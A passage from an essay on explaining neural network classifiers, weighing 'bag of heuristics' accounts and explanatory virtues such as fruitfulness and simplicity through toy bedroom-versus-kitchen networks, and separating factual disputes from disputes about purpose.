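- minimal, so that it includes nothing unnecessary, and
- comprehensible, so that people can understand the heuristics and how they combine, probably with help from AI.

Ben's account would fail the faithfulness requirement. Of the two accounts of network A, the bedroom rule and the weighted sum, the rule would also fail, because it leaves out weights that sometimes decide the label. The post allows several explanations of a network, but its standard is stricter than that might suggest.

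Its author estimates that one prediction might involve between 1,000 and a million heuristics, which makes the explanation hard to call comprehensible. The author also concedes that almost anything can count as a bag of heuristics if the bag is large enough. Since a heuristic can be a lookup, even a table of every input and output could count as a bag of heuristics. The faithfulness requirement excludes such a table for an ordinary classifier, because the classifier doesn't look up its labels. A list of heuristics for one prediction also may not show what the network would do with a different image, in which case it wouldn't satisfy an interventionist.

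### Virtues for choosing between explanations

The problem of rival accounts has already come up in research. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite two teams that studied the same algebraic task and produced explanations of the same model that both seemed valid but contradicted each other. To choose between such accounts, they collect "explanatory virtues" from the philosophy of science. These are properties that are supposed to make an explanation more likely to be true:

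- Accuracy is the probability that the explanation gives to the observations it was based on, and fruitfulness is the probability it gives to new ones.
- Precision is how much the explanation rules out. A prediction that one particular label will appear is more precise than a prediction that some label will.
- Unification and co-explanation are about connecting several observations instead of handling each one separately.
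- Consistency means that the explanation doesn't contradict itself, and falsifiability means that some observation could refute it.
- Simplicity can mean few entities, a short description or a short program that generates the explanation. These measures may rank two explanations differently.
- Lawfulness means using general principles about neural networks.
- An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would increase log(accuracy) − complexity.

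They consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important for choosing between valid explanations.

Suppose network B labels a lamplit photograph "bedroom", and nobody can inspect its weights. One possible rationale is that the photograph shows a bed, a pillow and no sink. Another is that the light is warm. Both correctly predict B's labels for all 100 earlier photographs, so if each allows a 5% chance of error per label, they are equally accurate. They are also equally precise, because each predicts one label for every photograph. The warm-light rationale is simpler in the sense that it has one condition instead of three.

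B is then given ten images of daylit bedrooms and labels them all "kitchen". Under the lamplight rationale, the probability of this result is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Under the bed rationale, it is 0.05^10, about one in 10 trillion, so the lamplight rationale is far more fruitful.

A defender of the bed rationale could add the condition that the light must be warm. The new version fits all 110 photographs, but it is easy to vary. Deleting the pillow, the bed or the sink shortens it without making it less accurate, and deleting all three leaves only the lamplight rationale.

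The virtues are less decisive when both rationales describe the network reasonably well. For network A, the bedroom rule is simpler, but the weighted sum is more accurate for a half-hidden bed or a large heap of cushions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't assign fixed weights to the virtues. They expect researchers to trade them off according to their goals, so a clerk would probably prefer the rule and an engineer the weighted sum.

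It is also unclear how much more likely a simple explanation of a trained network is to be true. A classifier may use an untidy collection of cues, such as fingers and a greenish background to identify a tench, so preferring simple explanations could lead to the wrong one, even though simple theories have often done well in physics. Fruitfulness seems a safer criterion, as long as the new photographs include some for which the rival explanations predict different labels.

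### Disputes about facts and disputes about purposes

Some of these disputes are about facts that evidence could settle, such as whether B's label depends on lamplight, whether Ana or Ben is right about unit 1, and whether a readable classifier can match a black box on a particular set of photographs. Explanatory optimism is also meant as a factual claim, but it must be stated more precisely before anyone can test it.

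Other disputes depend on what somebody wants to do with the explanation. No experiment could settle whether a complete record of the arithmetic deserves to be called an explanation, or how much detail the bedroom rule may leave out. Some purposes justify ignoring a small weight in network A, but claiming that network B's label depends on a bed would be wrong whatever the purpose.

Rudin's argument involves both a factual question about whether a simplified account is wrong about some inputs and a value judgment about how many such errors a hospital should tolerate.

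When a network has more than one candidate explanation, the choice between them can be a matter of fact or of convenience. If two explanations predict different results for some intervention, at most one of them can be right about it, even if nobody has done the experiment. If they agree about every possible intervention, convenience may be the only basis for choosing. Méloux and colleagues compare this second case to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. Physicists generally use whichever makes the calculation easier.
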